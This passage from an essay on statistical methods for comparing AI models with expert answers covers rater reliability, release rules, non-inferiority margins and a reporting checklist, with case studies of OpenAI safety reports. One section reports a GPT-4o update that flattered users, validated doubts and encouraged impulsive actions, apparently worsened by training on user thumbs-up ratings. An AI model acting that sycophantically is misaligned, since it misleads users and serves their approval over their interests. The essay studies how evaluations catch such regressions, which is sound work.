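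Suppose the ratings vary for two reasons. Real differences between answers contribute a variance *T*, and each rater's independent error contributes a variance *E*. The reliability of one rater is *r* = *T*/(*T* + *E*). Averaging *k* raters leaves *T* unchanged and divides the error variance by *k*, so the reliability of the average is *T*/(*T* + *E*/*k*). In terms of *r*, this is:

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

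With three raters (*k* = 3) and a single-rater reliability of *r* = 0.272, the reliability of their average rating, *R*, is 0.816/1.544, or 0.529, which matches the published value. Raising *R* to 0.80 would take 11 raters per answer. For clinical accuracy, where one rater's reliability was 0.087, it would take 42. The specialists agreed much more about empathy and actionability (0.324 each) than about whether the advice was correct.

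The pooled figures also reflect the gap between the AI system and the clinicians. The AI's answers averaged 4.37 out of 5 and the clinicians' 3.58, and raters who all notice that gap will appear to agree. Single-rater reliability was 0.154 within the AI's answers alone and 0.045 within the clinicians'. The panel could therefore identify the better source, but individual specialists hardly agreed on which of the clinicians' answers were good.

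That is a serious limitation when the aim is to find unsafe answers. The specialists raised a major safety concern in 3 of 432 ratings for each source. Those three concerns could all be about one answer that everyone considered dangerous, or about three different answers, each considered dangerous by only one specialist.

Some researchers publish only the reliability of the average, which can look impressive. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, had five experts score diagnoses and prescriptions from 16 AI models and 60 physicians. They report reliabilities from 0.748 to 0.940 and call the scoring highly reliable. By the formula, those figures imply a reliability of about 0.37 to 0.76 for one expert. The answers also varied widely in quality, because some models gave nearly the same diagnosis to patient after patient,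 and experts can easily agree that such answers are bad. The reliability of the five-expert average fell from 0.870 to 0.668 on the physicians' prescriptions alone.

### When raters disagree about scores but agree on the winner

Li, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*, compared an AI system with 17 hearing specialists on 58 simulated consultations in Chinese and English. Two of four specialist raters scored each consultation without knowing who had conducted it. The reliability of a single rater's scores was 0.57, which is only moderate, and the reliability of two raters' averaged scores was 0.73.

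All four raters nevertheless favoured the AI, by between 0.64 and 2.34 points on a five-point scale. When the same rater scored both consultations for a case, the AI received the higher score in 107 of 115 pairs, the same score in 3 and a lower one in 5. The AI's average lead stayed between 1.10 and 1.60 points whichever rater was left out of the analysis. The raters disagreed only about the size of the lead, so moderate reliability doesn't undermine the conclusion that this panel preferred the AI.

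The results for individual raters also showed how much one rater affected the comparison between languages, which the overall reliability did not. The rater who gave the AI its 2.34-point lead scored only Chinese consultations. Without that rater, the AI's lead in Chinese fell from 1.75 points to about 1.3, and roughly half of the apparent difference between the languages disappeared.

Agreement among the raters can't show that they were judging the right things. The researchers used the same 21-item checklist to develop the AI's instructions and to score the consultations. Any gaps in the checklist would affect all four raters equally.

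### What random disagreement costs

Random errors pull a win share towards 50 percent. Suppose raters must pick a winner and each picks the wrong answer with probability *e*, independently of the others. If the true win share is 50 percent plus *δ*, the measured share will average 50 percent plus *δ*(1 − 2*e*).

Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so *A* = (1 − *e*)² + *e*². Rearranging gives (1 − 2*e*)² = 2*A* − 1. The number of comparisons needed is inversely proportional to the square of the distance from 50 percent, so it rises by this factor:

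1 / (2*A* − 1)

The table applies it to a model whose answers are in fact better in 60 percent of comparisons. With error-free raters, 263 decisive comparisons are needed to detect that advantage with 90 percent power.

| Agreement between two raters | Each rater's error rate | Win share the raters would show | Increase in comparisons | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 60.0% | 1 | 263 |
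| 90% | 5% | 58.9% | 1.25 | 329 |
| 80% | 11% | 57.7% | 1.67 | 438 |
| 70% | 18% | 56.3% | 2.5 | 658 |
| 60% | 28% | 54.5% | 5 | 1,315 |

The factor of 2.5 applies only when a developer starts from a guess about what perfect raters would find, because a win share from a pilot study already includes the raters' errors. If a pilot shows a win share of 56.3 percent, the ordinary formula gives about 660 comparisons, and multiplying that by 2.5 would add about 1,000 unnecessary ones.

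The formula also requires two-way verdicts and independent errors. It doesn't work with GDPval's agreement of 70.8 percent, for example, because that figure gives half credit when only one grader calls a tie. If all the raters lean towards longer answers, their errors aren't independent. They will agree more often, and the formula will give a lower number of required comparisons even though the result is biased.

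Noise in the ratings can also hide a decline in a release decision. With 70 percent agreement, differences shrink to about 63 percent of their true size. A candidate whose win share is truly 7 points lower than the current model's would appear only 4.4 points lower, and could pass a test with a 5-point margin if the sample were large enough. More prompts would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the shrinkage. Using better raters would help correct it, as would using several raters per pair if their errors are independent.

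### Schools of thought

If doctors disagree because they belong to different schools of thought, their average rating depends on how many from each school the evaluators recruit. Suppose one school wants every possible warning in an answer, and the other fears that long warnings put people off. Both schools see no difference on 200 of the 400 pairs. On each of the other 200, one school prefers the model's answer and the other prefers the expert's.

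| Who judges (invented) | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins-or-ties rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First school | 120 | 200 | 80 | 80% |
| Second school | 80 | 200 | 120 | 70% |
| One doctor from each, with split votes recorded as ties | 0 | 400 | 0 | 100% |

Each school thinks the model loses on at least 80 prompts, but the combined tally contains no losses. A third doctor would settle the disagreements, but the result would be the tally of whichever school had two members on the panel. The average rating from a hundred doctors, divided evenly between the schools, would show no difference between the model and the expert, which neither school believes. The Spearman–Brown formula would still show reliability rising with every pair of doctors added, because it treats the split as random error.

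When raters can choose a win, a tie or a loss, a split vote can also be recorded as a tie. If three doctors each choose a different option, there is no majority, and evaluators may record a tie even though only one of the doctors chose it.

Evaluators can tell real disagreement from random error by having doctors judge some pairs a second time without telling them. Doctors who keep reversing their own verdicts are making random errors. If they repeat their verdicts but still disagree with one another, the disagreement is probably real. Jafari and colleagues doubt that discussion would help then, since it might only pressure one expert into giving up a defensible view. They suggest asking experts to describe their approach before they start, then publishing the ratings separately for each approach.

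Raters sometimes split over policy, such as whether an AI must remind users that it isn't a professional. That decision belongs to the developer, who can make it in advance and then ask raters only whether the reminder is there. A split over whether an answer is dangerous is a reason to review it again. If one doctor in three thinks the advice could kill someone, a fourth and fifth opinion are more useful than a majority vote.

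### What to report

Researchers often describe agreement as "moderate" or "almost perfect" using a scale that Landis and Koch proposed for kappa in 1977. Landis and Koch acknowledged that its boundaries were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. Geijer and colleagues say the scale shouldn't be used for AC1, but Kim and colleagues use it to call an AC1 of 0.81 "almost perfect".

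No agreement threshold can settle whether a tally is trustworthy. The diabetes and audiology panels clearly preferred one source despite poor or moderate reliability. Two inattentive doctors who call nearly everything a tie, on the other hand, would have excellent raw agreement. Geijer and colleagues recommend reporting at least two measures of agreement. Evaluators who count wins, ties and losses can do better by publishing a table for each criterion that shows how often one rater's win was another's win, tie or loss. Readers can then calculate any measure they like and see whether the raters agreed on the losses as well as the ties.

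Evaluators should also publish each rater's own tally, the results with each rater left out in turn, and the number of raters per pair. If they report the reliability of an average, they should give the single-rater figure beside it. All of this requires enough pairs with more than one rater. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, the system gave reviewers unreviewed answers first to cover as many as possible, so too few answers received a second review to draw firm conclusions about agreement. Assigning a random sample of pairs to several raters from the start would avoid this.

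AI judges need the same checks and a comparison with human experts. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), an AI reviewer and three human experts looked for major errors in 40 data analyses. The AI agreed with the human majority on 70 percent of the analyses, with an AC1 of 0.52, while pairs of humans had an average AC1 of 0.30. The higher AC1 doesn't prove that the AI was a better judge, because a majority vote is less noisy than one person's opinion and so easier to match. A fairer test would compare the AI with each expert individually.

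Raw accuracy is also a poor summary of an AI judge that looks for rare failures. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two criticisms made the same point. Against 164 pairs labelled by hand, it recognised 87.1 percent of the matches (its sensitivity) and 96.8 percent of the non-matches (its specificity). They then corrected its results with the Rogan–Gladen formula:

true rate = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

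If a judge with the same error rates flagged 5 percent of a model's answers as unsafe, the corrected failure rate would be about 2 percent, because most of the flags would be false alarms. The correction works only if the judge's error rates are the same on the new answers as on the labelled ones, so developers should repeat the human check for each new model, especially if it writes in a different style.

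## From the tallies to a release decision

Once doctors have judged both models on the 400 prompts, the developer needs a rule for making a release decision from the tallies. Two careful people can reach opposite decisions from the same tallies because they disagree about what to do when the data leave room for doubt.

### Three release rules

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three rules. Each uses the estimated change in score, *D*, its standard error, *SE*, and the margin, *m*. *D* is negative if the candidate did worse.

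| Rule | Release the candidate if | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | *D* ≥ −*m* | The estimated decline is within the margin |
| No detected harm | *D* + 1.645 × *SE* ≥ −*m* | The data do not show a decline larger than the margin |
| Non-inferiority | *D* − 1.645 × *SE* ≥ −*m* | The data rule out a decline larger than the margin |

The values 1.645 standard errors above and below the estimate are two one-sided 95 percent bounds, roughly the best and worst changes that still fit the data. The estimate rule uses neither bound. The no-detected-harm rule uses the best case, so uncertainty favors the candidate, while the non-inferiority rule uses the worst case, so the developer keeps the current model until the evidence for the new one is good enough.

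### The rules applied to the 400 prompts

The candidate that turned many wins into ties is a good test case, using a margin of 5 points. The developer takes each prompt's old and new verdicts from the table of changes and scores the difference. The two measures differ only in how they score a tie: the half-tie score counts it as 0.5, and the wins-or-ties rate counts it as 1.

| Change in verdict | Prompts | Half-tie score | Wins-or-ties rate |
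|---|---|---|---|
| Win to tie | 64 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Win to loss | 6 | −1 | −1 |
| Tie to win | 8 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Tie to loss | 12 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Loss to win | 2 | +1 | +1 |
| Loss to tie | 20 | +0.5 | +1 |
| No change | 288 | 0 | 0 |

For the half-tie score, the differences across the 400 prompts add up to −28, an average of −0.07, or a decline of 7 points. The squared differences add up to 34, an average of 0.085. Subtracting the square of the average difference (0.0049) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.283. Dividing that by the square root of 400 gives a standard error of 1.4 points. The bounds are 2.3 points either side of −7, at −9.3 and −4.7.

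The same steps for the wins-or-ties rate give a change of +1 point, a standard error of 1.6 and bounds of −1.6 and +3.6. Each rule then compares one figure with −5.

| Rule | Half-tie score | Wins-or-ties rate |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | −7: keep the current model | +1: release |
| No detected harm | −4.7: release | +3.6: release |
| Non-inferiority | −9.3: keep the current model | −1.6: release |

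The candidate passes all three rules on the wins-or-ties rate, but only the no-detected-harm rule on the half-tie score. Even the strictest rule can't detect a decline that doesn't change the score. For example, the 64 wins that became ties don't affect the wins-or-ties rate.

The margin here is 5 points of the half-tie score, which equals 10 points of wins minus losses, twice the margin in the earlier examples. With the earlier margin, the candidate would fail all three rules on the half-tie score.

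### Why less data can help a bad candidate

A smaller test makes the no-detected-harm rule easier to pass, because its larger standard error raises the upper bound. The next table shows the largest observed decline that each rule allows, with the same margin and standard deviation.

| Prompts | Estimate | No detected harm | Non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 points | 14.3 points | None; the candidate must gain 4.3 |
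| 100 | 5 points | 9.7 points | 0.3 points |
| 400 | 5 points | 7.3 points | 2.7 points |
| 1,600 | 5 points | 6.2 points | 3.8 points |

A developer who uses the no-detected-harm rule can improve a bad candidate's chances of release by testing it less, whereas a non-inferiority rule gives the developer a reason to collect more data.

Zhang and colleagues calculate how often each rule would release a candidate that is truly 20 points worse, when the margin is 5 points and the standard error is 10. The no-detected-harm rule would release it 56 percent of the time, and the non-inferiority rule would release it less than 0.1 percent of the time.

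In the simulations mentioned earlier, one group of test examples got worse by 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1, just beyond the margin of 0.02. The table also includes the estimate rule and smaller numbers of groups.

| Harmful candidate released | 1 group | 8 groups | 32 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No detected harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Non-inferiority | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

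The figures in the middle row rise because the researchers used a standard correction for false alarms, which requires stronger evidence of harm when there are more groups. Under this rule, the correction makes a harmful release more likely, even though it sounds cautious.

The 99.7 percent figure looks worse than it is, because a decline of 0.022 is hardly more harmful than the 0.020 the developer had agreed to accept. The 20-point example is the stronger argument against the rule.

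The estimate rule is stricter but still unreliable. If the true decline exactly equals the margin, the rule releases the candidate about half the time, however large the test. Brom and Weigang found a similar weakness when they chose the confidence level above which a model's decisions should reach a target accuracy. When they chose it by estimated accuracy, the decisions missed the target in 147 of 190 evaluations. A method that required a statistical bound to clear the target succeeded in all 190, although it failed in some later tests on new data.

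The non-inferiority rule can also block a good release. In another simulation by Zhang and colleagues, every group improved slightly, so the right decision was to release. With 512 examples per group, the rule approved the release 96 percent of the time when there was one group, but only 24 percent of the time when there were 32. Keeping the current model can also be unsafe, because the delayed candidate may fix a dangerous fault. The no-detected-harm rule can make sense for an urgent repair that the developer can quickly reverse. For a routine replacement of a model that works, the developer can usually wait for more data.

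### Several criteria and several candidates

If the developer requires non-inferiority on every criterion, each test can keep its 5 percent risk of error without correction. If the candidate is unacceptable on avoidance of harm, the developer can release it by mistake only if it passes that test, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. The tests on accuracy and clarity can only add chances to stop it. FDA guidance on drug trials likewise lists "co-primary" endpoints, all of which must succeed, among the cases where the risk of error doesn't grow or needs no statistical adjustment.

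This reduces power, as separate tests for groups of prompts do. The 24 percent above is the chance of passing all 32 tests when they are independent and each has about a 96 percent chance of success. When Zhang and colleagues made the groups' results perfectly correlated, the pass rate rose to 96 percent. Results on criteria that doctors judge from the same answers will usually fall between independence and perfect correlation.

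A candidate can also pass every test and still be slightly worse on every criterion, because each test allows a margin. A developer who wants to promise an improvement has to test for one separately.

Choosing among several candidates on the same data requires a correction, because the developer needs only one to pass by chance. If 20 candidates are all just beyond the margin, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of passing, at least one will pass 64 percent of the time. When Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 slightly unacceptable candidates without a correction, the developer released one in 97.5 percent of trials. Dividing the 5 percent by the number of candidates cut this to 3.0 percent.

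With that correction, testing ten equally good candidates with a 5-point margin takes about 467 prompts instead of 269 for the same 90 percent power. The developer could use fewer prompts by picking the favourite on one set and testing only that model on a fresh set. The developer could also fix an order in advance, test the candidates in turn and stop at the first failure. Patching a failed candidate and retesting it on the same prompts brings the problem back, because the developer has used those prompts to choose the patch.

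### How drug regulators set a margin

All of this depends on the margin, and drug regulators have more experience with margins than AI developers do. The American drug regulator's guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (FDA, 2016), defines two limits. The larger, M1, is the whole benefit of the existing drug over a placebo, so a new drug that loses that much may not work at all. The smaller, M2, is the largest loss that doctors would accept.

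The FDA illustrates this with reteplase, a drug that dissolves clots after a heart attack. In past trials, an older drug, streptokinase, reduced deaths by about 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo. The FDA took the cautious end of the confidence interval, 2.1 points, as M1. It then decided that a new drug should keep at least half of that benefit, which set M2 at 1.05 points. A trial ruled out an increase in deaths of that size, and the FDA approved reteplase.

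An AI developer could set a margin in a similar way, using an old model in place of the placebo. Suppose the current model's half-tie score is 12 points higher than the score of a model the developer withdrew for poor advice, and the lower end of the interval is 8 points. With a margin of 8, a candidate could pass even if it were no better than the withdrawn model. Requiring the candidate to keep half of the 8-point improvement gives a margin of 4.

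But a fraction alone isn't enough. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) points out that a large benefit doesn't make a large loss acceptable, and says the margin should reflect what the loss would mean for patients. On 400 prompts, a 5-point decline in the half-tie score could mean 40 wins that became ties or 20 wins that became losses. Doctors could look at examples of both and say whether they would accept them. For dangerous answers, a margin on the failure rate is easier to judge. At a million answers a day, an increase of 0.1 percentage points adds 1,000 dangerous answers.

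The EMA also advises against an "arbitrary achievable margin", one that researchers choose because their trial can meet it. If a trial of realistic size can't rule out an important loss, the researchers should admit that. By this standard, Brom and Weigang needed a better reason for their 2-point margin, which they chose to suit their sample.

Researchers also may not widen the margin in advance just because they expect the new drug to have other advantages. They can weigh those advantages in the final decision, once the trial has demonstrated them. Similarly, a developer who expects a candidate to write more clearly should not decide before testing to allow it more harmful answers.

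The FDA's guidance covers only effectiveness, while the EMA's draft also covers safety trials meant to show that a drug doesn't raise a risk by too much. Both regulators normally use a two-sided 95 percent interval, which replaces 1.645 with 1.96 and halves the risk of a false pass to 2.5 percent. This change wouldn't alter the decisions in the 400-prompt example.

Passing the test doesn't mean that two drugs, or two models, are equally good. Suppose a comparison on 1,600 prompts shows a decline of 2 points, with bounds of −3.2 and −0.8. The candidate passes if the margin is 5 points, although the data clearly show that it is worse. The EMA adds that the decision also depends on the trial's quality and on the drug's overall benefits and risks.

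AI researchers seldom state a margin. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed model, a smaller version that is cheaper to run, was nearly as good as the original. None came with a numerical margin set in advance. The sample is small, and Singh doesn't call any of the claims false, but readers had no agreed standard to check them against.

### The GPT-5.6 update

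OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the safety report that is the source of some HealthBench scores given earlier, also compares the safety of GPT-5.6 Sol with that of its predecessor in ChatGPT, the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. Automated tests, without expert reference answers, measured how often each model's responses complied with OpenAI's policies in difficult conversations that earlier models had often handled badly. Some tests used fixed conversations, and others used simulated users who responded to the model.

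| Responses within policy | June model | August model | OpenAI's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 94.3% | 90.6% | Comparable |
| Self-harm, fixed conversations | 93.7% | 93.4% | Comparable |
| Emotional reliance, simulated users | 98.9% | 96.1% | Comparable |
| Gore | 82.7% | 76.5% | Significantly worse |
| Sexual content | 97.0% | 91.4% | Significantly worse |
| Self-harm, simulated users | 96.7% | 90.1% | Significantly worse |

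OpenAI uses "comparable" to mean that it found no statistically significant difference. This is the no-detected-harm rule with a margin of zero, so the verdict depends heavily on the size of the test. OpenAI published no sample sizes or confidence intervals for these tests. However, the extremism scores of all six models in the report match whole numbers of passes out of 53, which suggests that the test had only about 53 conversations. If so, the June model passed 50 and the August model passed 48. Two extra failures could easily be chance, but a test this small also couldn't rule out a decline of 12 percentage points.

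The tests of how the models treat teenagers also seem to have been small. The eating disorder score rose from 63.5 to 80.8 percent, yet OpenAI found no significant differences in that set of tests. If a gain of 17 points wasn't significant, a decline of the same size probably wouldn't be either.

In the self-harm test with simulated users, the share of responses that broke the policy tripled from 3.3 to 9.9 percent, a significant increase. OpenAI released the model anyway, explaining that experiments with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

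There are good arguments for that decision. The simulated users were deliberately difficult, and OpenAI warns that error rates on such tests don't represent ordinary use, which matters more. The August model also did better on this test than the May version of its predecessor, which scored 85.2 percent. It made roughly 60 percent fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on the tests OpenAI reports, and keeping the old model would have left users with those errors.

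But "no increase observed" is again the no-detected-harm rule, applied to rare events. Suppose an experiment covers 100,000 conversations with each model, of which 100 per model concern self-harm. If the true failure rate in those conversations rose from 1 to 3 percent, the developer would expect about one failure from the old model and three from the new one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A missed regression would be most dangerous for people at risk of self-harm, and simulated users make such failures easier to find.

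OpenAI was right to look at real use, but those experiments would justify overruling the simulated test only if they were large enough to rule out an increase beyond a stated margin. OpenAI published no figures from them, so readers can't tell whether they were large enough.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI had already reversed a release that did well with users. On April 25, 2025, it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that proved sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

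Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so the testers had only an impression to weigh against the good results. OpenAI relied on those results and released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

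None of the three rules would have prevented the mistake, because each applies only to scores that somebody has measured. User preference was also a poor substitute. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believes this probably made the sycophancy worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. A model that has learned to please users will tend to do well when similar users judge it.

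After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block releases over problems such as deception or unreliability based on indirect measurements or expert impressions, even when tests with users looked good. The August 2026 decision seems inconsistent with the spirit of that promise, because OpenAI again let favourable results from users outweigh a warning. However, the 2026 evidence was much better, provided there was enough of it, because OpenAI looked directly for undesirable responses, whereas the 2025 results from users mainly showed whether people liked the model.

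### When a win is a warning

Underrating a model's dangerous knowledge is worse than overrating it, so a cautious developer assumes that the model has this knowledge until tests rule it out, and adds safeguards in the meantime.

Suppose experts compare a model's answers about pathogens with specialists' answers, and the developer has decided to add safeguards if the model is as good as a specialist, which means a half-tie score of at least 50 percent. The model scores 46 percent with a standard error of 3 points, so the one-sided bounds are about 41 and 51 percent. The developer adds the safeguards because the upper bound is above 50 percent, even though the estimate is below it. With four times as many prompts and the same score, the upper bound would fall to about 48.5 percent, and the developer could leave the safeguards out. Here, too, the riskier choice should require more data.

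A tie with a specialist is also a warning, so for a release decision it should count as much as a win. The wins-or-ties rate is therefore the cautious summary.

OpenAI follows part of this logic. It ran the safety tests for the August update at the lowest effort setting, which most people use, and the tests for dangerous abilities at the highest. The updated Sol exceeded OpenAI's warning thresholds on three of four biology tests related to helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI classed the model as "High" capability, which requires extra safeguards, without waiting for the fourth.

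OpenAI was less cautious about the next level, "Critical", which covers helping an expert develop a new kind of threat. The model did not exceed the threshold on either of two tests, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. Yet the same report describes test results as a lower bound on the model's ability, because better prompting or further training might reveal more. Results below the threshold therefore can't show that the model lacks the ability. To rule it out, OpenAI would have to estimate how much those methods could add.

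Safeguards this cautious can also block biologists with legitimate questions. A developer could reasonably accept more of these false alarms when the knowledge might help someone start an epidemic than when it could do only limited damage.

### A checklist for the release report

Singh proposes that anyone who claims two models are equivalent should state a margin, test against it, report how many individual results changed, compare the sample size with the number required, and publish the result for every test item. Average accuracy can hide these changes because they largely cancel out. Across 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals, the typical share of items on which one model was right and the other wrong was about five times the typical difference in accuracy. The two accuracies were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these the models got different items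 right.

A comparison with expert answers needs a longer list because the reference answers and the raters can also be at fault. The right-hand column shows the entries for the invented candidate.

| What to report | Entry for the invented candidate |
|---|---|
| The prompts, and who wrote the reference answers under what conditions | 400 health questions, with each doctor's specialty, time limit and tools |
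| Wins, ties and losses for each criterion and both models | Accuracy: 120, 200 and 80 for the current model; 60, 264 and 76 for the candidate |
| Changes on individual prompts | 82 worse, 30 better, 18 new losses |
| The margin, the reason for it and when the developer set it | 5 points of the half-tie score, set before testing, with the doctors' reasons |
| The release rule | Non-inferiority on every criterion |
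| The estimated change and its bounds | −7 points, from −9.3 to −4.7 |
| Prompts needed and prompts used | 269 needed for 90 percent power if the models are equally good; 400 used |
| Candidates tested on these prompts, and early looks at the results | One candidate, no early looks |
| Rater agreement for each criterion | Accuracy: 70 percent raw agreement, kappa 0.52 |
| Failure rates and the severity of losses | Dangerous losses up from 2 to 10; failure rate not yet measured |
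| Evidence that points the other way, and why the developer overruled it | Wins-or-ties rate up 1 point; overruled because it misses wins that became ties |
| The decision | Keep the current model |
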